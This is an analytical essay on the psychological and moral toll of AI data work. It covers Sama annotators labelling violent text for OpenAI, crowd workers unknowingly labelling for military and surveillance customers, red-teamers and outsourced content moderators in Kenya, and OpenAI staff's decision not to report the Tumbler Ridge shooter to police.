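The annotators at Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, knew more than most annotators about their work, and they complained mainly about the material. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI wanted to train a detector for such content, and it later built the detector into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that three contracts worth about $200,000 covered the work. About three dozen people did it, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. At least one of them knew the client was OpenAI, since she asked its researchers how to label an ambiguous passage.

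Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words long. At 250, they would have about two minutes for each. Sama says it asked for 70, which would allow almost eight. Perrigo put take-home pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour, and Sama put it at $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said had to cover all its costs. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

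OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that annotators could opt out of any work without penalty. But junior annotators earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and those Sama later moved to other projects lost the bonus.

Sama itself refused to continue the work. In February 2022 it began collecting images for a separate OpenAI project, and a billing document listed some of the first 1,400 images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that its East African team immediately raised concerns with executives. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling, eight months early. Its motives are disputed. Four employees said managers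 had blamed the cancellation on a critical article in *TIME* about Sama's moderation work for Facebook, and three days after that article appeared, the chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work was ending.

Sama could stop the whole project, which no annotator could have done by skipping a passage. But when it did, most of the annotators moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. One recalled being told that the company did not want to expose them to such content again, and replying that they provided for their families through this work. None of the four in Perrigo's report expresses guilt about the detector, which was meant to protect other people from the kind of text they had to read.

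### Labels for armies and police

In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to the platform that became Figure Eight as part of its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to build AI that would help analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. Crowd workers labelled objects in the images to train Google's model to distinguish buildings, trees and other things. According to leaked documents, the finished system would let officials click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it. The account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military.

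Some Google employees resigned over Maven when they learned of it, but the executive had heard of no ethical concerns among the crowd workers. This is poor evidence that the workers did not mind, because Figure Eight sold similar labelling to makers of driverless cars. A worker who had spent a week marking trees and then read about Maven could not easily tell whether they had contributed to it.

Later news about Maven would not have settled the matter for the crowd workers either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase, and a crowd worker who believed it did would still not know whether their own labels had made any difference.

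The evidence about Appen is also incomplete. The company held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Two of them mention Somali, including one for a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcripts. American forces have been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, so Ismail may have helped an army that was bombing the country he had fled. However, the Bureau could not establish that his tasks were connected to the military. "Will", who managed Appen's Somali transcribers, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and generally thought they were peaceful. But on one project he felt as if he was part of a war somewhere, and he was uncomfortable that he could not get further answers.

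GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* recounts a stronger case, in which the Bureau found in 2024 that gig workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped train facial recognition used to suppress dissent in Russia. The workers uploaded photographs and drew rectangles around people in CCTV footage. According to GIJN, reporters who later looked into Mindrift concluded that the industry was opaque by design. They may be right, although ordinary commercial confidentiality would hide the customer's identity just as well.

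Krystal Kauffman found out more than most annotators do about where her work might be going. She had studied geology and took up crowd work on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2015 while recovering from health problems. In *Done Data Work?* (2026), Kauffman describes marking whales, nesting cranes and tortoises in aerial and satellite pictures for a customer called GeoHIVE. She looked forward to these tasks until one asked her to mark border crossings, with examples that showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. She tried to believe that the labels would help people who needed food or water, finished a few sets, and then stopped taking GeoHIVE's work. After she had stopped, she looked up its owner, Maxar, and found that it had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

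Kauffman still does not know what her labels were for. She writes of "overwhelming regret and sadness" that they could easily have helped to catch people who had families and lives to lead. This is close to moral injury as Litz and colleagues define it, because she regrets something she did herself. However, she does not report the lasting loss of function that a clinician would look for. Her refusal also depended on the customer's wording, since she might well have carried on if the instructions had asked her to mark "paths".

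### Distress, anger and guilt

Annotators' complaints are easy to confuse because one person can have several. The Sama employee with recurring visions was distressed by what he had read and may have had secondary traumatic stress. Anger at pay and secrecy is more common in public statements. Kenyan annotators told 404 Media that they were at the "bottom of the bottom" of the supply chain, and others complained about cheap labour in 7 News' *ChatGPT, Google, Meta and Amazon* (2025). The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project begun in 2024 in which data workers study their own workplaces, has published many first-hand accounts of insecurity, low pay and trauma.

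Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the Bureau that annotators sometimes find out that a project has put others in danger and then "continue blaming" themselves. She was describing guilt, which can't be inferred from distress or anger. She spoke about annotators in general and gave no numbers.

These complaints also need different remedies. Shorter shifts and better counselling might have helped the team at Sama, but they would do nothing for someone who draws boxes around trucks, sees nothing upsetting and later discovers that the customer makes missiles. Higher pay wouldn't help that person much either. Secrecy is harder to classify. An employer who knowingly hid from refugees that their work had a military use in the war they fled might have betrayed them in Shay's sense. A platform that routinely withholds every customer's name is a much weaker case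 of betrayal.

### Writing the harmful prompt

Red-teamers take a more direct part in what upsets them, because they write some of it. At Covalen, a Dublin contractor, about 500 annotators checked the output of Meta's AI models against the company's rules, and some of them wrote elaborate prompts to get around the models' safeguards. One of them, Nick Bennett, said in WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* (2026) that they once had to spend days on end pretending to be suicidal, and that the work also included posing as a paedophile.

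The main evidence that this work causes moral injury comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested models, and interviewed 22. They report moral injury as one of the lasting effects, both from seeing material that offended people's values and from red-teaming itself. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs and learn how people there talked. Red-teamers could also feel worse about themselves the more skilled they were at making a model produce harmful output.

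That finding is plausible, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. The survey asked about sleep and intrusive thoughts but did not use a moral injury scale. On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked longer without a break slept worse, but these hours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in sleep (a correlation of 0.43). No study seems to have measured moral injury among annotators or red-teamers, so nobody can say how common it is.

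One red-teamer in the study liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. Using such a list is much like relaying an order in Caspar's experiments. It may well spare people some guilt while making what they type feel less their own doing. That tradeoff seems worthwhile in red-teaming, since the prompts go to a machine and the purpose is to make it safer.

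Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, make the fullest argument that employers should treat these effects as a workplace hazard. They call the work "interactional labor", in which the red-teamer imagines a malicious user, acts the part, records the resulting harm and starts again. Red-teamers help create the material they see, whereas moderators mostly look at what other people have made. The researchers look to other professions for ways to protect red-teamers. Actors, for instance, also play villains, and therapists may have to come to terms with their own part in a harm.

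The paper presents no new data on red-teamers. It relies on *AURA*, with which it shares an author, on a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work, and on comparisons with other groups. Some of these comparisons are distant, such as those with soldiers who have killed and slaughterhouse workers, who have more symptoms of trauma but whose killing was real. A closer comparison is Mel Slater's repetition of Milgram's experiment in virtual reality, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text. The experiment shows that pretending to hurt someone can be unpleasant at the time, but not that it causes lasting shame. The paper also acknowledges that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, though people who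 disliked the work may have been less likely to take it on or stay.

### Warnings

A warning lets people refuse a task before they see its content. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowd platforms, 16 in industry and seven in universities, and found that the designers largely decided for themselves whether to warn workers. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen everything on the internet. Another stopped asking workers for feedback, believing they would exaggerate. A third said their company had a policy on telling workers about risks but that nothing would happen to anyone who ignored it. Only one described a department that reviewed every part of a task before workers saw it.

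Some task designers had a scientific reason to tell workers little in advance: a warning about bias may change the spontaneous reactions to biased text that a study is meant to collect. One academic chose not to limit a task to workers who had agreed to sensitive material, because the study needed people who were still sensitive to it. Other designers thought warnings improved the data, since an unprepared worker may type one word to get past a painful question.

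In a second study by the same group, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three people from platforms about possible designs. The workers wanted clear warnings, but several designers feared these would drive workers away. One worker had wanted to skip part of a task that was too distressing, but saw no option except to finish. Several workers thought anyone who stopped because of the content should get at least partial pay, and some designers agreed. Workers also wanted more pay for distressing tasks, but one designer worried higher pay would tempt sensitive people to ignore the warning.

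The samples are small, and the researchers recruited many participants through referrals, so the studies are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The studies also deal with warnings about disturbing material, which could be thorough without mentioning that the customer is an army.

### What refusing costs

Skipping a task is the cheapest way to refuse. On a crowd platform, it may cost a worker a few cents. GeoHIVE, for example, paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 pictures. Quitting after starting a task costs more. A designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that they could leave at any time without harm, but they would lose their pay if they did.

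Declining a whole project, as Kauffman did, means losing the income from it. For an employee, it can also mean defying a manager. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked more than 200 staff to record their faces while talking to colleagues, to train its chatbot Grok on facial expressions. Some opted out, according to Futurism's *Grok's New Face*. The company wanted a permanent, worldwide licence to use their likenesses. Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that a later notice called the recordings a job requirement. xAI denies forcing anyone. Ani is a flirtatious animated companion that xAI released later, and it is unclear whether the recordings helped create it. The reported objections were about privacy and consent, so this is a documented refusal but weak evidence of moral injury. The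 company could still go ahead with recordings of those who agreed, although it could not get a refusing employee's face from anyone else.

Workers who quit lose their whole income. Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that one former xAI worker left because of the sheer amount of upsetting material, which sounds like distress rather than an objection to the product. A former Covalen annotator came closer to conscientious objection, but only after she had spent 14 months training Meta's AI. In September 2026, she warned anonymously in the Irish Examiner's *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'* that Meta's plan to rely on AI for moderation would not protect children.

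Organising spreads the risk among annotators, who have so far used it mostly to defend their livelihoods. Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026) reports that hundreds of Covalen workers marched on Meta's European headquarters in May 2026 over planned layoffs. They demanded better severance pay, as many would receive none because they had worked there for less than two years. Kinyua's association has also asked companies to disclose who wants the work done and why.

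Kauffman's simpler proposal is that platforms let annotators tick a box to avoid work on weapons and surveillance. Platforms already exclude her from some tasks because she has ticked a box to say that she doesn't own an iPhone. With the new box, annotators would lose much less work by refusing. If one project in fifty served an army and annotators could not tell which, they would have to turn down all fifty to be sure of avoiding it, which would mean giving up the job. With the box, they would lose about 2% of their work if the projects were of similar size. The box would work only if customers told the platform truthfully what the work was for, and it could not help someone whose transcript a firm sells to a military buyer years later.

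## Outsourced moderators of Facebook and TikTok

Content moderators decide whether a post, picture or video may stay on a social media platform. Many annotators never learn what their labels are for, but a moderator knows that the post will either stay up or come down. This makes it easier to imagine a moderator feeling guilty about a particular decision. Researchers have surveyed several hundred moderators and found a great deal of distress, but none of the surveys described here used a moral injury scale.

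### From the queue to the classifier

Meta and TikTok outsource much of their content moderation. Sama, the San Francisco firm that also labelled text for OpenAI, moderated Facebook for sub-Saharan Africa from its Nairobi offices from 2019 until early 2023. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a journalist from the Tigray region of Ethiopia, became a moderator there in March 2021. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) describes the job based on her own experience and interviews with former colleagues, whose names she changed.

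Meta's software put each item that needed review into a queue as a "ticket". The moderator opened it, compared it with Facebook's written rules and chose an action, such as deleting it. Sama's moderators had 50 seconds for each ticket, which would come to 576 tickets in an eight-hour shift. Moderators elsewhere often have less time, about 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025).

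Sama scored moderators' decisions for accuracy, and each language team had a quality analyst. Moderators who scored below 90% lost a quarterly bonus of $100, about an eighth of basic pay at $1.50 an hour. In practice, accuracy meant agreement with Facebook's rules, so a moderator who deleted a post that seemed dangerous but that the rules allowed had made an error. A team in Dublin amended the rules. Every two weeks, the moderators in Nairobi met to discuss posts on which they had disagreed.

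Meta also used their decisions to train software to find similar posts automatically. One judgment could therefore affect posts that the moderator never saw.

### How many are unwell

For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators across Africa and interviewed 15 of them. Their main measure was the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress over the past week. A score above 20 indicates at least moderate-to-severe distress. The average score was 21.9, and 55% of respondents were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range.

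The team reports that 78% of Meta's moderators were in this range, compared with 47% of TikTok's. However, the 47% matches only the former TikTok moderators (16 of 34). The figure was 32% among current TikTok moderators (14 of 44) and 38% for both groups combined. All 49 Meta respondents had left the job, so the fair comparison is with the former TikTok moderators.

Even that gap may not be due to the platform, since the two platforms hardly differed once the researchers adjusted for factors such as exposure and employment. But they also adjusted for the use of drugs or medication, which may result from the distress, so they could have removed part of a real difference.

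The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because Meta had moved the work to a secret site, where taking part might have got people into trouble. They found participants through moderators' online groups, with help from members, and their team included Gebrekidan and other former moderators. This approach probably won the trust of people who had signed non-disclosure agreements but also attracted people with grievances, so 55% is not a reliable estimate for African moderators in general.

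Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 on the scale and current ones 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues see this as evidence of lasting harm. The gap could also exist because the people in the worst health were the most likely to leave, or because leaving often meant losing their income in a foreign country. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't, which is consistent with an effect of lost income, but healthier people also find work more easily.

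Spence and DeMarco gave the same questionnaire to moderators at an international company, and the average score was only 10.7. Of the roughly 200 moderators there, 160 replied, so it is unlikely that only the unhappiest did. Abdelkadir and colleagues use this result to argue that African moderators are worse off than others. They may be, but their jobs also exposed them to distressing material more often. About 66% of the African respondents saw it several times a day, while about 29% of the company's moderators saw it daily. Within the company, moderators with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher than those with weekly or monthly exposure. An earlier online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, also linked more frequent exposure to more distress.

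Questionnaires can overstate how many people have a disorder. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. Rates were similar among 19 moderators around Seattle, with five (26%) above the cut-off for PTSD and eight (42%) above the one for depression. But when trained interviewers assessed the same 19 people, they diagnosed current PTSD in only one.

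The interviewers found more severe symptoms among the moderators than in the comparison group, and three moderators had a current mood disorder, while nobody in the other group did. These numbers are very small, but the 26% figure is still best read as the share of moderators who need a proper assessment.

Gauthier and colleagues also asked about working conditions. The number of hours people spent on distressing material each day did not predict PTSD or depression, perhaps because most spent only a few hours on it and there was little variation to detect. People who thought their employer cared less about wellness were more depressed, but their opinion of the workplace did not predict how depressed they would be three months later. Depression may have made them judge their employer more harshly.

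The best predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". This sounds like the shame in Litz's account of moral injury. But the questionnaire had no question about whether the thoughts came from anything the person had done, and people with depression have such thoughts even when they have done nothing wrong.

For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had reviewed images of child sexual abuse. The interviewees described having intrusive thoughts, avoiding children and shutting down emotionally, all of which fit secondary traumatic stress. One felt a personal responsibility towards a child in the material years after the abuse. The researchers suggest that the work "could manifest as moral injury" for some moderators, but they base this on the definition of moral injury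 and on studies of volunteer moderators who felt guilty about enforcing rules they disagreed with.

### Moderating the war in Tigray

If moderators suffer moral injury, it is likely to be found among those who reviewed content from the war in Tigray. Fighting between the Ethiopian government and Tigray's regional forces began in November 2020 and lasted two years. Four months into the war, Sama hired eight speakers of Tigrinya, the region's language, several of whom had fled the fighting. The eight spent their shifts looking at massacres and at calls to kill their own people, often without knowing whether their families were alive. Sama put them on a team with Amharic speakers, some of whom sided with the government, and the team argued so bitterly over the hate speech rules that managers could not resolve the disputes.

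Some posts had terrible consequences. In late 2021, Facebook users called Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, a "snake" and urged others to act against him quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead, as Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. A moderator who had left those posts up because of the rules or a lack of time could well have felt responsible for his death.

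Gebrekidan discusses the killing, but the people she quotes describe helplessness, not leaving up posts that they expected to cause harm. Ajab Gatoni, a mother, had to review a video of a man trying to rape a one-year-old. She said the worst part was that she could only watch, process the ticket and go on working, and that some of the videos kept coming back. This fits Litz's definition of a potentially morally injurious event because she witnessed a terrible wrong that she could not prevent, though she was right to process the ticket.

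The lack of such testimony doesn't prove that nobody had the experience. Gebrekidan asked mainly about working conditions and mental health, and people who are ashamed of a decision may not volunteer it.

Moderators faced a clearer moral conflict over taking posts down. In *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, Dinika describes Abrha, who fled Tigray for Nairobi in 2021 and then moderated posts about the war, where he found a picture of his cousin's body. He did not see how he could stay neutral when his own people were the victims, or label their angry replies as hate speech. Moderators also had to delete footage of atrocities while Tigray was cut off from the internet and the outside world was paying little attention. Some may have felt they were hiding evidence, although none of those quoted says so.

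Some moderators do express shame in their testimony, but about what the job did to them rather than how they judged posts. Chukwu Akinyemi, a Nigerian Christian, told Gebrekidan that he now saw himself as a "wicked man" because reviewing pornography for three years had left him addicted to it, as well as to alcohol and drugs. Gebrekidan, writing as Berhane in *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, describes the shame former moderators feel at having been exploited and then discarded.

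Betrayal by the employer is a far more common theme. Sokoro Thabiti had expected to work in a call centre and felt "betrayed and lied to". Moderators told Abdelkadir's team that what they said to company counsellors reached their managers. An employer who conceals the nature of the job from refugees, and then lets counsellors inform on them, nearly meets Shay's definition. Meta told Dinika that it requires its contractors to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock. Sama's chief executive has said she regrets taking the Facebook contract.

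Gebrekidan and Dinika both co-wrote the survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues, so these accounts are less independent than they look. The accounts agree in detail, but researchers outside this group would need to check how typical they are.

### A labour problem or a moral wound

Abdelkadir and colleagues think the employment system causes much of the harm. Their interviewees described low pay, constant surveillance and work permits that their employers had let expire. One said that his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Another calculated that the two therapists on duty could see at most 42 people a day, when more than 200 were on shift. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, describes economic and sexual harms as well as psychological ones. If this view is right, secure contracts,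 valid permits and independent therapists would help most.

*Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) argues that moral injury is "particularly acute" among moderators and data labellers, who must carry out decisions they consider harmful or lose their jobs. It argues that therapy for individuals would not be enough, because the decisions themselves would have to change.

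The essay by Skeadas and colleagues compares moderators with soldiers but includes no measurements of moderators. It also repeats the claim that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, though that figure probably reflects exposure to morally injurious events rather than injury itself. Skeadas and colleagues rightly call for more research.

The two views overlap, since a worker may experience an expired permit or a leaked counselling session as a betrayal, but they lead to different predictions. A researcher could start testing these with the written descriptions that respondents give on the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. Moderators who wrote about lying recruiters would have a different problem from those who wrote about a post they had left up or a video they couldn't forget.

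The platforms' own records would allow a better test, because they could show how often an analyst had marked a moderator wrong for deleting a post. If moderators who were often overruled in this way felt more lasting guilt than colleagues with the same pay and managers and similar material, working conditions alone could not easily explain the difference. If guilt fell sharply when an employer improved pay and counselling but left the rules alone, the case for working conditions as the cause would be much stronger. Either study should assess people before they start the job, which Gauthier and colleagues did not do. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked people in a resilience programme for 18 months, so following moderators for long enough is feasible.

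For now, trauma and bad working conditions explain most of what moderators have reported. Moral injury from betrayal is plausible, particularly in Nairobi. There is much less evidence for moral injury from moderators' own decisions, but hardly anyone has asked them about it.

### Lawsuits and diagnoses in Kenya

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would lay off its 260 Facebook moderators because Meta had ended the contract. Former moderators sued both companies and the new contractor, Majorel. They claim that Meta and Sama got rid of them for trying to form a union, and that Majorel then refused to hire anyone who had worked at Sama.

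In December 2024 The Guardian reported that more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. The diagnoses came from a psychiatrist's assessment, which is better evidence than a questionnaire. However, the people assessed were taking part in the litigation, and the total does not show what share of all moderators would receive the same diagnosis. A diagnosis of PTSD also does not show that someone has a moral injury. According to Gebrekidan, many of the former moderators have not been able to afford the regular therapy they need.

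The courts have not decided who is responsible. In September 2024, a Kenyan court confirmed that Meta could face trial in Kenya over the dismissals and the alleged working conditions. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama in 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. The dispute over moderators' mental health continued in November, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. In the United States, Meta's moderators received a $52 million settlement in 2020.

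Meareg's son has brought a separate case with another Ethiopian and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. A ruling against Meta would also matter to the moderators, because it would place responsibility on the people who designed and ran the system. Without such a ruling, it is easier to blame the few people in Nairobi who were supposed to catch the posts.

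### Strikes and unions

African moderators usually cannot skip a ticket they object to, however graphic it is. Switching to another kind of content can also be difficult. Botlhokwa Ranta, a South African who worked at Sama, told Dinika that after her sister died, her boss refused to move her to less traumatic material even though there was an opening.

Some moderators therefore tried to act together. Daniel Motaung asked Sama for better pay and conditions, got no answer and began to organise a strike. Sama fired him, and the moderators split between those who wanted to strike and those who were afraid to. In 2023 more than 150 moderators founded the African Content Moderators Union. Richard Mathenge, one of its leaders, believes he lost his job as a team lead because of his union work. A former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir's team he could no longer get moderation jobs because he had sued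 his employer.

The organisers have mostly demanded better pay, safer conditions and the right to unionise. Because they have objected more to the terms of the work than to the work itself, most of their collective refusal is not conscientious refusal.

A strike over the rules could worsen the harm the moderators want to prevent, because hate speech may stay online for longer. A labeller who refuses to mark trucks for an army doesn't have this problem. The eight Tigrinya speakers were hard to replace, so they had more bargaining power than most annotators, but using it could have put their own families at greater risk. If they had instead agreed to delete any post they thought dangerous, whatever the rules allowed, the Amharic speakers could have done the same, and each side might have silenced the other. Written rules protect users from moderators' prejudices, even if they sometimes force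 moderators to act against their consciences.

Employers can also move the work to another country. Meta has shifted its moderation from Kenya to Ghana. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research group Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that moving such jobs is very easy and drives down wages and protections. TikTok told the Bureau that automation now removes 80% of the content that breaks its rules. Moderators who train such systems gradually make a future strike less effective.

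A Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. This should make organising safer for those who still have jobs. That April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports.

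## The OpenAI staff who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account

Outsourced moderators decide whether a post stays up, but investigators employed directly by AI companies sometimes have to judge whether a user is going to hurt someone, and they may need a manager's approval before warning anybody. In June 2025, OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. The company banned the user but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

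### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. According to one of the later lawsuits, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process as it stood in April 2026, after the company had changed some of its rules. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious harm get a deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. If the process was similar in June 2025, the first reviewer could probably have dismissed the case alone, but evidently did not.

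About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of February 2026. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* adds that some of them urged the company's leaders to contact the police. It seems that none of these employees could refer the case on their own authority. In a blog post that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism, OpenAI said a small team of reviewers could ban accounts themselves, but said only that "we may refer" imminent threats to the police.

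Any of the dozen staff could still have warned the police with a single unauthorized phone call. But the caller would probably have broken confidentiality rules and risked their job over a threat they could not be sure was real.

Whoever had the final say could have told the police without taking that risk. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

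The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. If so, the employees who had wanted to call the police could not have known that the user was back.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). About two dozen other people were injured.

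It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, and they might have known things that OpenAI did not, such as whether there were guns in the house. But they might have visited and found no grounds to intervene.

### Who made the decision

In April 2026, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims of negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition. The families allege that a specialised safety team concluded the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people, and urged the company's leaders to act.

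Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), one complaint claims that the decision came from the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff thinks it is true but may not yet have direct proof. Lehane is not a defendant.

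Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations had played any part. His remarks do not identify who made the decision.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The plaintiffs say the investigators found a *credible* threat, while OpenAI says it found no *credible and imminent* planning. An investigator could have accepted both claims. The shooting was eight months away, so a rule requiring imminence could have ruled out a report even if everyone was worried. In that case, the investigators would have disagreed with the rule rather than with the person who applied it. The company's internal messages could settle this, particularly if they show who rejected the recommendation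 and whether that person mentioned publicity.

### Reporting too much and too little

OpenAI defends weighing the risk of violence against users' privacy and the harm that needless reports can do. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, and some write violent fiction or talk about violent thoughts they will never act on. A mistaken report could send armed officers to a teenager's home. Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it might pass conversations to the police.

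A rule about who may call the police therefore has to limit both missed attackers and reports of harmless people. Suppose OpenAI investigates 10,000 accounts in a year, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. Each investigator recommends reporting 40% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else. If one investigator reads each account and can report it alone, the police receive reports on 4 attackers and 200 harmless people. If 12 investigators read each account and any one of them can report it, the police receive reports on nearly all 10 attackers and roughly 2,150 harmless people. If three of the 12 must agree, those numbers fall to about 9 attackers and 15 harmless people.

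These invented figures make the last rule look better than it is, because colleagues' mistakes are rarely independent. All 12 might be alarmed by a novelist's notes or miss a careful attacker. The rule would also be expensive. But agreement among several investigators is better evidence than one person's opinion, so a manager should need a strong reason to overrule it. The public does not know how many of the dozen staff at OpenAI wanted to call the police.

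Human reviewers can also miss a danger. In a separate California lawsuit, a woman says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her claims are accurate, reviewers had the authority to reverse the deactivation and used it badly. Giving the Tumbler Ridge investigators more authority might have helped in that case, but it would not make their judgment reliable in every other case.

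### The apology, the new rules and the lawsuits

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in February and said afterwards that "of course, a failure occurred here", according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags an account. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can judge the risk imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

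O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its rules before the shooting. If it had applied the looser criteria to old cases then, it might have reported the account to the police in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could help the staff as well as the public, because investigators who lost an argument under the old rule would have it reconsidered.

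In April, Altman told the town's residents in a letter in the local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed the letter was genuine. Altman could apologise for the company without saying who had made the decision.

The September lawsuits brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation and called the withdrawal inexcusable and disgraceful.

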